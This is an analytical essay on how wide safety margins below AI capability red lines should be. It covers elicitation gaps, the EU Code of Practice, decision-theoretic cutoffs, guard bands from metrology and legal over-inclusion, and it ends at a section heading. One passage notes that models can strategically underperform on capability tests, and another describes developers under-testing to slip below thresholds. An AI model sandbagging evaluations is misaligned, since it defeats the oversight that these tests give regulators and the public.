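# The costs of over-inclusion when AI capability thresholds carry wide safety margins

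## What a capability margin is and which models it catches

A capability threshold is a level of skill at a dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, at which an AI model's developer must take special precautions. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models publish these thresholds in their safety policies, and the European Union's guidance for companies under its AI Act also relies on them. Older industries tend to limit risk directly. In British nuclear power, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is considered unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers rarely have such figures, so they use capability as a stand-in for risk.

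Capability tests can understate what a model can do, so rules and company policies often add a safety margin, with precautions beginning some way below the dangerous level. The margin guards against a model that does poorly in testing and later turns out to be dangerous. It also catches models that would never have reached the dangerous level, and their developers and users bear the burden of precautions those models didn't need.

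### One test, four outcomes

The **red line** is the score on a test of a dangerous skill at which a rule or policy requires strong safeguards or forbids release. In the examples here, it is 100 points. The **elicitation gap** is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better prompting, better tools or fine-tuning (further training aimed at the task). If a model scores 88 in its developer's test and a determined outside team later gets it to 104, the gap is 16 points and the model's full capability is 104. The **capability margin** is the distance below the red line at which obligations begin. With a margin of 15, they begin at 85.

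| Model | Score in the test | Full capability | Elicitation gap | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 88 | 104 | 16 | Rightly caught |
| B | 88 | 93 | 5 | Over-included |
| C | 80 | 103 | 23 | Missed |
| D | 60 | 70 | 10 | Rightly left alone |

Model B is an **over-included model** because the margin catches it even though its full capability is below the red line. Model C is a **missed model**, one that is not subject to the obligations even though its full capability is above the line. The developer sees only the scores, so it cannot tell A and B apart.

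Let *s* be a model's score and *g* its gap. The rule catches a model when *s* ≥ 85, and the model is over the line when *s* + *g* ≥ 100. So the rule misses a model only if its gap exceeds 15 points, and it over-includes a model only if the score lies between 85 and 100 and the gap is too small to bring the total to 100. If every model had a gap of exactly 15, the rule would sort all of them correctly, so large gaps alone don't cause over-inclusion. Errors arise because the gap varies between models in ways the developer can't see. Widening the margin to 25 would catch model C, but it would also catch every model scoring from 75 to 84, including those with almost no gap.

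An over-included model is different from a **wrongly blocked request**, which is a harmless request that a safeguard refuses. A safeguard on a model that belongs under the rule may still refuse a student's innocent question about viruses, while an over-included model may be subject only to paperwork and never refuse anybody. The two errors occur together when an over-included model gets a strict filter, because its users then face refusals that a correct classification would have prevented. Data on refusals can therefore indicate some of the harm from over-inclusion, but they don't measure how often it happens.

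Companies can also apply a margin without naming a number. In a **precautionary classification**, a developer treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. The width of such a margin depends on how uncertain the developer is at the time.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The best-known written requirement for a margin is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale damage.

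Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs has to define tiers of capability for each serious risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one of them must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk, and it must allow for:

- changes in the source of the risk, for instance a model that improves after the assessment;
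- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or a poor record of similar assessments;
- safeguards that people circumvent, switch off or subvert.

Only the middle item is the elicitation gap in the sense used above, though the first is close to it. The last does not depend on how capable the model is, so two companies with identical models could properly set different margins.

Measure 4.1 doesn't specify how wide a margin should be or how to determine its width. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, so a company could argue that a margin wider than necessary isn't appropriate. The recitals, which guide interpretation, could support either narrower or wider margins, since one calls for measures in proportion to the risk and another invokes the precautionary principle where data are poor. A signatory must describe its margins in the report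 it files with the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The public gets at most a summary, so outsiders have little chance to compare the width of companies' margins.

The margin's width matters because under Measure 4.2 a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, reassess and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall the model. The chapter also encourages companies to reduce the uncertainty that the margin covers. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, and must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve. They should also have enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. A company that tests this well has a fair case for a narrower margin.

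### Provisions that shrink the margin's reach

A company has fewer obligations for a "similarly safe or safer model". It picks a reference model that was on the market before the chapter appeared or has already passed a full assessment. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and if no other known difference would raise the risk. The company can then skip independent outside evaluations, free access for outside researchers, and the published summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

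The concept doesn't exempt companies from Measure 4.1, and they must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for what they don't know about the reference model. Suppose the reference model scored 80 and this second margin were 5 points. A new model that scored 79 would look safer but wouldn't qualify, because it would need a score of 75 or less. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

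The comparison also requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, so not every company can use it. The Code presumes that a company has this knowledge of its own earlier models, but of other models only if it has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. A newcomer without an accepted model of its own will often have nothing to compare against.

The other provision, Commitment 6, obliges signatories to protect unreleased models from theft by attackers including a team of about ten experienced professional hackers with several months and up to a million euros. This involves encryption, access controls, background checks on staff and regular attempts to break into their own systems. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption, unlike the previous one, has no margin built in. In the running example, if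 a downloadable model has a full capability of 95, the developer of over-included model B (93) still owes the reports and evaluations but not the security programme.

The reasoning behind it is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds very little risk. Here, **open-weight models** set the baseline, which rises with every release. Anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, and their developers cannot recall them. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that these models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If that's right, Commitment 6 becomes unnecessary for most closed models within about a year of their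 reaching the frontier.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, distrust this sort of comparison when developers use it to justify new open-weight releases. They describe a slippery slope in which each release becomes the baseline for the next, so total risk can grow quickly even though each step looks small. This objection has less force against the security exemption, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one that is freely available, however quickly total risk is growing.

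### Halfway to the human expert

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity are among the few to have specified how wide a margin should be. They start from Anthropic's red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which they describe as human expert level. For models intended for open-weight release, they advise setting the threshold well below that, for example halfway to human expert level, because risk estimates are uncertain, elicitation is incomplete, users can strip safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

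In the running example, where 100 is expert level and 0 is no skill, a threshold halfway to expert level has a margin of 50 points instead of 15. But if halfway is measured from a novice with a search engine, who might already score 40, the threshold is 70 and the margin is 30. Raman and colleagues offer the halfway figure as an example, without deriving it, and say they want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

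They also suggest a less blunt method, comparing the threshold with the upper end of a confidence interval for the model's effect and testing a larger sample if the interval overlaps the threshold. Unlike a fixed halfway line, this margin narrows as testing improves. But it covers only sampling error. A test that under-elicits the model in every run will produce a narrow interval that is too low.

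A halfway rule would have caught models that are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a test of tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model, and other open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated human expert score. But OpenAI's own study of the model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), found that it fell well short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after extra training for that task. Whether a halfway rule catches a model therefore depends heavily on which test the rule uses.

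### How large the gaps are

A sensible width would follow from measured elicitation gaps, and since 2025 there have been some decent measurements. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied only how much computation a model may spend on a task. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They took six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, and let them work on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than the usual ones, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The models could also submit answers repeatedly. The gains, averaged across models:

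| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 (± 11.0) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 (± 10.4) |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 (± 1.0) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 (± 0.3) |
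| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (± 0.4) |

No single margin width fits these tests. On a test that behaved like HealthBench, a 15-point margin would over-include nearly every model scoring between 85 and 99, at least as far as extra computation is concerned. On one that behaved like FrontierMath, the same margin would be too wide for some models and too narrow for others, because the spread is nearly as large as the mean.

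The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the set had only 12 problems, so a single problem is worth more than eight points. In half the runs the experimenters told the model whether each answer was correct, and on Humanity's Last Exam that raised the gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. A hacker gets this kind of feedback just by running an exploit, whereas someone growing a pathogen mostly has to wait for it.

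The elicitation gap also depends on the token budget of the first test. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, where the table shows almost none. The summary starts from a budget of one million tokens, while the table starts from the much larger budgets that testers commonly allow on those benchmarks. Because the gap depends on the test as well as the model, a rule that sets a margin achieves little unless it also sets the test budget.

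The gaps are bigger for hacking, which is itself a dangerous capability. AISI measures how long a task can be, in skilled-human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A 15% margin is far too small to cover that sevenfold difference. If the red line were 10 hours, obligations would have to begin at about an hour and a half to allow for it. Newer models also gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did, so a margin wide enough for last year's models may be too narrow for this year's.

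Computation is only one way to raise a model's score. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues improved a hacking agent's score by more than 40% over its baseline with eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Earlier, researchers raised the success rate on a popular hacking benchmark from 40% to 92% in five weeks by reworking the software around a model. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) cites this as a sign that published scores run low. Most of these results come from hacking, mathematics and software, where a model can check its own work, so they're weak evidence about gaps in biology.

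### Why over-inclusion seldom comes to light

Showing that a model was over-included would require testing it again, more fully, and finding it still below the red line. The new test would need strong tools, fine-tuning, and a token budget large enough that the score stops rising. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test ends as a lower bound, and on its simulated network attacks, models kept improving up to 100 million tokens without plateauing.

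OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the nearest thing to such a check. Before release, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computation by training the model to stop refusing and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The trained model still performed below OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be under its "High" threshold. So by OpenAI's assessment, a halfway rule on the tacit-knowledge test would have over-included gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product with its own methods and against its own red line (meaningful help to novices, not expert skill), but few other developers have published as much.

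Part of the reason is that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's result shows what its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning budget brought out, and that a third party with a better set-up can exceed it. Models can also strategically underperform on capability tests. Even fuller testing can establish only that a model has not crossed the threshold so far, and that conclusion gets weaker as tools improve.

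Cost matters too, although a single run is fairly cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so cost grows exponentially with the success rate. A reliable estimate also takes many tasks and many repeats.

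A developer that has already paid for safeguards gains little from proving them unnecessary on a model it will soon replace. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires companies to update a report when something undermines their case that the risk is acceptable, but no comparable rule requires them to reassess a model that may be safer than they assumed. A model whose capabilities haven't changed is also exempt from the six-monthly update. Outsiders are badly placed to do the reassessment themselves because, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), company thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. An attack may reveal a model that the thresholds missed, but the only sign of an over-included model is a product that people couldn't use, or could use only in part.

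### What over-inclusion costs, and where the evidence comes from

There is no count of over-included models, so the evidence has to come from the burdens that margins impose on every model they catch, rightly or not. Developers spend money and staff time on testing, documentation and reporting. Users of closed models face filters, refusals and limits on access. Open-weight releases come late or not at all, and because no partial safeguard survives a download, users tend to get either full access or none. Smaller developers may have to spread the same fixed costs over fewer customers, although some rules exempt firms below a revenue threshold or lighten their duties.

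When one model is unavailable, its users, harmless or malicious, can turn to another. This substitution reduces both the burden of over-inclusion on ordinary users and the protection that a margin provides.

The evidence varies widely in quality. Decision models can show how wide a margin should be if someone supplies the probabilities. Regulators and their critics estimate compliance costs before a rule takes effect, so their figures are forecasts. Companies that classified models as a precaution have left some record of what followed, and there are case histories of open-weight releases, including DeepSeek's release policy. The data on small firms come from earlier regulation in other fields, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

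A margin's costs have to be weighed against forecasts of the harm a missed model could do. One way to compare them is the **break-even reduction**, the smallest cut in the probability of harm that would justify the margin's cost. Suppose a margin costs $50 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $100 billion. The margin pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points. Nearly all the disagreement is over the two cost estimates and whether a given margin achieves a cut of that size.

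## Decision models: how wide a margin should be

The right width for a margin depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a single model, decision theory reduces the problem to three inputs: the loss from burdening a harmless model, the loss from missing a dangerous one, and the probability that this model is dangerous.

### The cutoff

Let *p* be the probability that a model's full capability lies above the red line, given its test score. Let *C* be the cost of imposing the obligation on a model that doesn't need it. Let *H* be the net loss from leaving a dangerous model without it, meaning the expected harm that the obligation would have prevented, minus what the obligation would have cost. A regulator who imposes the obligation can expect to waste (1 − *p*) × *C*, since the burden is wasted only if the model is harmless. A regulator who doesn't impose it can expect to lose *p*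 × *H*. Imposing is the better choice when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the cutoff, which is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 1% if missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as burdening a harmless one.

Turning the cutoff into a margin requires knowing how the elicitation gap varies. A model that scores *d* points below the red line has actually crossed it if its gap is at least *d* points. So the margin should be the value of *d* at which the chance of a gap that large falls to the cutoff.

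In an example with invented numbers, the gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, and *H* is $2 billion. If the obligation costs $20 million, the cutoff is 20/2,020, or about 1%. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean about 1% of the time, so the margin is 5 + 2.33 × 5, or about 16.7 points. If the obligation costs $500 million, the cutoff is 20% and the margin is 5 + 0.84 × 5, or about 9.2 points.

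Now suppose ten models score 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points below the line. The chance that a model has really crossed is 73% at 2 points, 27% at 8, 16% at 10 and 1.4% at 16. Adding up these chances gives the expected results of each margin:

| | Margin of 16.7 points | Margin of 9.2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models caught | 8 | 4 |
| Caught models that truly cross | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Over-included models | 5.7 | 2.0 |
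| Missed models | 0.006 | 0.30 |

Going from the wide margin to the narrow one removes about 3.7 false alarms and adds about 0.29 misses, which have an expected cost of about $580 million. Narrowing isn't worth it if the obligation costs $20 million per model, because it saves only $74 million, but it clearly is at $500 million per model, when it saves about $1.9 billion.

The wide margin is right for the cheap obligation, even though most of the models it covers are harmless. Among models 14 points below the line, 27 are harmless for each dangerous one, and imposing the obligation on all of them is still worthwhile. So a high rate of over-inclusion isn't enough to show that a margin is too wide.

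Some harms from false alarms are hard to include in *C*. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, warn that needlessly strict evaluations could lead people to distrust evaluations when a real risk emerges. This distrust builds up over many false alarms, so a formula that considers one model at a time will tend to understate it.

### One margin per obligation

With *H* and the gap held as before, the margin depends on the price of the obligation:

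| Cost of the obligation | Cutoff | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 0.05% | 21.5 |
| $20 million | 1% | 16.7 |
| $100 million | 4.8% | 13.3 |
| $500 million | 20% | 9.2 |
| $2 billion | 50% | 5.0 |

The more burdensome an obligation is, the narrower its margin should be. A policy that triggers every obligation at the same score will have a margin that is too narrow for the least burdensome one, too wide for the most burdensome one, or both. A better policy would require reporting far below the red line, add stricter security and filters closer to it, and restrict release only for models very near it.

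The table assumes that each obligation averts the full $2 billion loss, which is implausible for paperwork. Suppose a reporting duty costs $1 million and lowers the expected loss by only 1%, or $20 million. Its cutoff is then 1/21, or 4.8%, and its margin is 13.3 points, the same as for a $100 million safeguard that averts the whole loss. The margin depends only on the ratio of cost to harm averted, so a duty that averts no harm should have no margin, however little it costs.

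### Guard bands in metrology

Factories face a very similar problem when they inspect products, because their instruments are imperfect and a bad item can pass. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental body for the law of weights and measures, explains how to set inspection limits in such cases. The interval between the limit a product must meet and the stricter limit the inspector applies is called a *guard band*, and a capability margin is a guard band around the red line.

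Inspection has the same two errors. The *consumer's risk* is the probability that a bad item passes, and the *producer's risk* is the probability that a good item fails. Each is named for the party that usually bears the loss. With AI models, the consumer's risk falls largely on the public, and the producer's risk falls on developers and their users. For a given instrument and production process, moving the inspection limit to reduce one risk always increases the other.

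In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors, and 90 in 100 meet the specification. The supplier adds a small guard band and tests them all. On average, 16 in 100 fail, including 7 good ones, and one bad resistor passes. The share of bad resistors among those shipped falls from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejects are good.

Another example is a ball-bearing factory that wants no more than 0.1% of its bearings to be defective and still pass inspection. Without inspection, 4.2% would be defective. To reach its goal, the factory has to reject good bearings amounting to about 7.5% of its output, so nearly two thirds of its rejects are good. (The text gives this as 75 of every 1,000 bearings that *fail*, but by its own formula it is 75 of every 1,000 *made*.) That share is close to the one for the wide margin above, where 71% of caught models are harmless. The factory can count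 its mistakes by measuring the rejects again with a better instrument, but AI developers, as explained earlier, seldom can.

ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, sets a default guard band of two standard uncertainties (the standard deviation of the measurement error). If the errors are normally distributed, an item that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being bad. The previous section's 15-point margin happens to be equally strict in this example, because it equals the mean gap of 5 points plus two standard deviations. Anyone who adopts it under these assumptions is treating a false alarm as 1/43 as costly as a miss. With *H* at $2 billion, that margin is right for an obligation that costs about $47 million.

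The OIML guide doesn't specify the right balance. It supplies the probabilities and leaves the choice of limits to "business or policy decisions". It also assumes that people have already corrected for every known systematic error, which matters here because capability tests err mostly in one direction. If scores run 5 points low on average, the first 5 points of the margin only correct the score, and the other 11.7 points are the guard band.

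A rule without a margin also implies a judgment about which error is worse. In the example, a model that scores exactly 100 has an 84% chance of being over the line, because the gap is usually positive. Starting the obligation at that score makes sense only if burdening a harmless model is about 5.3 times as bad as missing a dangerous one.

Some authorities put the guard band on the other side of the limit because they want strong evidence before they act against someone. OIML gives the example of police using a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit, they should write tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. People who want regulators to prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it want the same kind of band. It would be the right kind if false accusations were the worse error.

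### Over- and under-inclusive rules in law

Even with a perfect radar gun, police enforcing a speed limit would fine a good driver doing 105 km/h on an empty road but not a tired one doing 95 in fog. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers conduct its purpose doesn't require it to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out conduct it should cover. Economists have studied the costs of legal rules since at least *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974).

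Legal over-inclusion covers more than over-included models. It also includes a model that is truly above the red line but harmless in practice, perhaps because nobody with bad intentions uses it or because other defences hold. A guard band can't correct this error, which comes from using capability as a stand-in for risk.

A more finely tailored rule makes fewer errors but takes more work to write, understand and enforce. One way to tailor a capability rule is to set a separate margin for each test. The formula gives a margin of about 37 points for a test like FrontierMath and 1.2 points for one like HealthBench, if one uses the average gains from extra computation that McFadyen and colleagues measured, treats their spreads as standard deviations, and keeps *C* at $20 million and *H* at $2 billion. But separate margins require good data on each test, which somebody has to collect and keep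 up to date.

The alternative is a standard, which states a goal and leaves the details for later. The EU code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a number, whereas the Berkeley researchers' suggestion of halfway to human expert level is closer to a precise rule. Rules usually take more work to draft because someone must settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to apply because each company has to work out what they require and each supervisor has to judge whether the company got it right. When a law applies to thousands of similar cases, a rule saves work by settling the question once. Only a few frontier models appear each year and they differ a lot, which favours a standard. But a standard leaves the margin's width to companies that have reasons to prefer a narrow one.

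Precise rules also become outdated. According to *Rules and Reversibility*, a law review article, judges who apply precisely worded rules have little incentive to ask whether current conditions still justify them. If a legislature set a 15-point margin when tests were poor, the margin could stay at 15 points after tests improved and catch more harmless models than it should. It could also become too narrow if elicitation gaps grow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academics wrote at the governor's request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to build in ways to update a threshold's value and, if necessary, replace the metric.

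### When a release cannot be undone

The decision models so far assume that the regulator or developer decides once, with the information at hand. Often they can also wait and test again, which is most valuable when a wrong decision can't be undone, as with the release of an open-weight model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when it discovers a problem, so wrongly clearing a dangerous model does harm only until then.

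The release method therefore affects *H*. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, the harm from each success, and an exposure factor. The exposure factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

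The ability to wait has an *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that delaying a harmless open-weight model by six months costs *D*, and that retesting it in the meantime has a probability *q* of settling whether it is dangerous. The delay costs (1 − *p*) × *D* in expectation, and it avoids an expected loss of *q* × *p* × *H*. So waiting is better than releasing now when:

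*p* > *D* / (*D* + *qH*)

In another illustrative case, withholding a harmless model forever costs $500 million, delaying it costs $100 million, and *H* is still $2 billion. If the retest is certain to settle the question, the cutoff for waiting is 4.8% and the margin is 13.3 points, whereas the margin for withholding permanently was 9.2 points. A model that scores 12 points below the line is therefore worth delaying but not withholding permanently.

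If the retest has only a one in four chance of settling the matter, the margin for waiting shrinks to 9.8 points. If the chance is below one in five (*D* divided by *C*), waiting isn't worthwhile, so a delay that nobody uses to learn something has little value.

The option to delay and retest also helps harmless models. Above the one in five mark, it is better than withholding a model outright, no matter how close the model's score is to the red line, because retesting will clear some of the harmless ones. A pause with serious testing can therefore do less damage than a refusal, even if it affects more models.

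### What a formal model of gradual adoption concludes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a much larger decision of the same type. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology has some probability of causing a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer the damage unless they can switch back, which some can't.

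It's best for a sector to adopt when:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*) − (*N* − *D*) / (*ρ* − *G*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, *G* and *g* are the growth rates of those technologies, and *D* is now the yearly damage after a disaster. The discount rate is *ρ*. The believed probability that the new technology is disaster-prone is *μ*, the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is disaster-prone is *λ*, and the chance that the sector can't switch back is *η*. The left side is this year's gain from adopting, which caution would give up. The right side is the yearly chance of being stuck in a disaster times the size of the loss. This is the same comparison as between (1 − *p*)*C* and *pH*, repeated every year.

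Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so *μ* declines over time. The planner should let the sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. If no sector were ever stuck (*η* = 0), the right-hand side would be zero and every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was better.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% belief that the technology is disaster-prone, an expected wait of 20 years for the disaster, a 50% chance of being stuck, and yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula implies that the first sector should switch after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and 9 in the faster one. So adoption starts sooner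 when the new technology grows faster, but it finishes later because the damage grows along with the technology, and because the planner values the far future more when growth is high, so a delay of a few years matters less.

These results depend on several assumptions. Damage after a disaster is proportional to how good the technology is, and it exceeds the benefits. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, the result about growth reverses, and faster growth means faster adoption. The planner is risk-neutral, and the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. Society also learns about the danger just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, that's a reason to try it early in a few sectors, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave for future work. They also say that faster adoption can be optimal if regulation prevents misuse, and that their parameter values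 are hugely uncertain.

The 40 and 60 years don't carry over to capability margins. They describe how long an entire economy should take to switch technologies, while a margin concerns one model, which will be obsolete within a year or two. The 20% belief is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, so it's hardly a measurement. The reason for waiting does carry over. Even a risk-neutral planner should wait when mistakes are permanent and time brings information, but this applies to an AI model only if both conditions are true of that model.

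Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, if a developer bears only a tenth of *H* but all of *C*, the cutoff formula reduces its preferred margin from 16.7 points to 11.7 for the $20 million obligation, and from 9.2 points to 2.2 for the $500 million one. A developer that withholds a harmless model also doesn't bear the full loss to its would-be users, which pushes its preferred margin wider. But a developer usually earns some money from users and nothing from preventing disasters, so it probably leans towards narrow margins.

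One remedy in the paper is a regulatory sandbox, where sectors with low potential for harm adopt freely and the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, as long as the firms bear less than the full damage. A capability rule could similarly set wide margins for biology and narrow ones for less dangerous skills, with a date on which each margin shrinks unless new evidence supports keeping it.

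### Where the rule is weakest

The formula's answer depends on its inputs, and most of them are guesses. The probabilities in the example come from an assumed bell curve, which can't be quite right because it gives 16% of models a negative gap, meaning that they did better on the test than they really can. Some models might do so through luck or because they had seen the questions before, but it is very unlikely that one in six would.

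OIML faces a similar difficulty with its ball bearings, whose wobble can't be less than zero, and switches to the gamma distribution, which has no negative values. Doing the same for the elicitation gap, with the same mean and standard deviation, changes the wide margin from 16.7 to 23.1 points and the narrow one from 9.2 to 8.0. The narrow margin, for costly obligations, changes little because it depends on fairly common gaps. The wide margin, for cheap obligations, depends on gaps that occur once in a hundred models, and nobody has measured the gaps of that many models (McFadyen and colleagues tested six).

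The shape of the curve matters even more for very wide margins. The Berkeley halfway rule gives a 30-point margin when measured from a novice who scores 40. With the bell curve and *H* at $2 billion, a margin that wide makes sense only for an obligation that costs less than $600. With the gamma curve, the limit is about $5 million. Anyone who supports such a margin for a costly obligation, such as withholding open weights, must believe that large gaps are much more common than under either curve, or that *H* is much larger than $2 billion.

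*H* is hard to estimate because most missed models would probably do little harm, but a few might do an enormous amount. Suppose a missed model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster and otherwise does nothing, so *H* is $2 billion. If the real chance is 0.1%, *H* is $200 million and the margin for a $20 million obligation is 11.7 points. If it's 10%, *H* is $20 billion and the margin is 20.5 points. Experience wouldn't quickly show which chance is right, because even at 10%, there's about a one in three chance that ten missed models would cause no disaster.

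The margin is less sensitive to *H* than one might expect. A hundredfold change in *H* moves it by about 9 points, while doubling the standard deviation of the gap from 5 to 10 points raises it by almost 12, to 28.3. Better measurements of the gap would therefore help more than modest improvements in forecasts of harm. If better testing halved the standard deviation to 2.5 points, the expected cost of errors across the ten models would fall by about $60 million with the cheap obligation and by about $750 million with the expensive one.

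But if the distribution of losses is so fat-tailed that its average is infinite, as some models of disasters allow, the cutoff falls to zero and the regulator should burden every model, however weak. Nobody can make policy that way, so in practice people cap the loss, and the choice of cap then determines the margin. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a milder version of the same conclusion. In their model, any chance of large damages makes a longer delay optimal, even if expected damages are small. Anterola and colleagues, who use expected harm to set thresholds, call their inputs for cyberattacks illustrative and conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to give a number.

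The formula also treats test scores as given, but developers choose how hard to test. A survey of legal precision on FindLaw notes that people facing simple tax rules may devise complicated schemes to get around them. A developer can get under a capability threshold much more easily, by testing with fewer tokens or poorer tools. If every developer in the example lowered its score by five points this way, the models 6 and 8 points below the line would fall outside the 9.2-point margin, adding about 0.7 expected misses, or $1.4 billion in losses. Three models would fall outside the 16.7-point margin, but they are much less likely to be dangerous, so the added loss would be about $260 million.

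Manipulation does the most harm where the obligation is expensive and the margin narrow, which is also where developers have the strongest reason to try it. A regulator could widen the margin by five points, but developers who tested honestly would then be over-included because of what others did. Rules on how to test, like those in the EU code, address manipulation directly and should allow a narrower margin for everyone, but they only work if someone checks that developers follow them.

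Finally, the formula treats each model separately, but their errors are probably correlated. Developers use similar tools and benchmarks, so a new prompting method that raises one model's score may raise them all. With the 9.2-point margin and independent gaps, there's a 27% chance of missing at least one of the ten models. If all ten share the same gap, the chance falls to 16%, but when that happens, an average of 1.9 models are missed. The expected number of misses is the same in both cases.

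The cutoff stays the same only if losses simply add up. If several dangerous models at once would overwhelm defenders, each would do more harm and the margins should be wider. But a second dangerous model may add little, because an attacker who already has one gains less from another. *H* then declines with each further model, and the case for a wide margin weakens. Correlation at least makes mistakes easier to correct, because a large gap in one model is a reason to retest all the others. Developers could then add safeguards to closed models that turned out to be over the line, but not to open weights that people had already downloaded.

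## Advance estimates of compliance costs

Using the cutoff formula requires an estimate of *C*, the cost of imposing an obligation on a model that doesn't need it. Regulators publish advance estimates of compliance costs to support their proposals, and trade groups and think tanks publish their own to argue for changes. Few of these estimates cover frontier models, and almost all give the cost of a whole rule without separating out the part due to its safety margin.

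### A reporting rule for at most 15 companies

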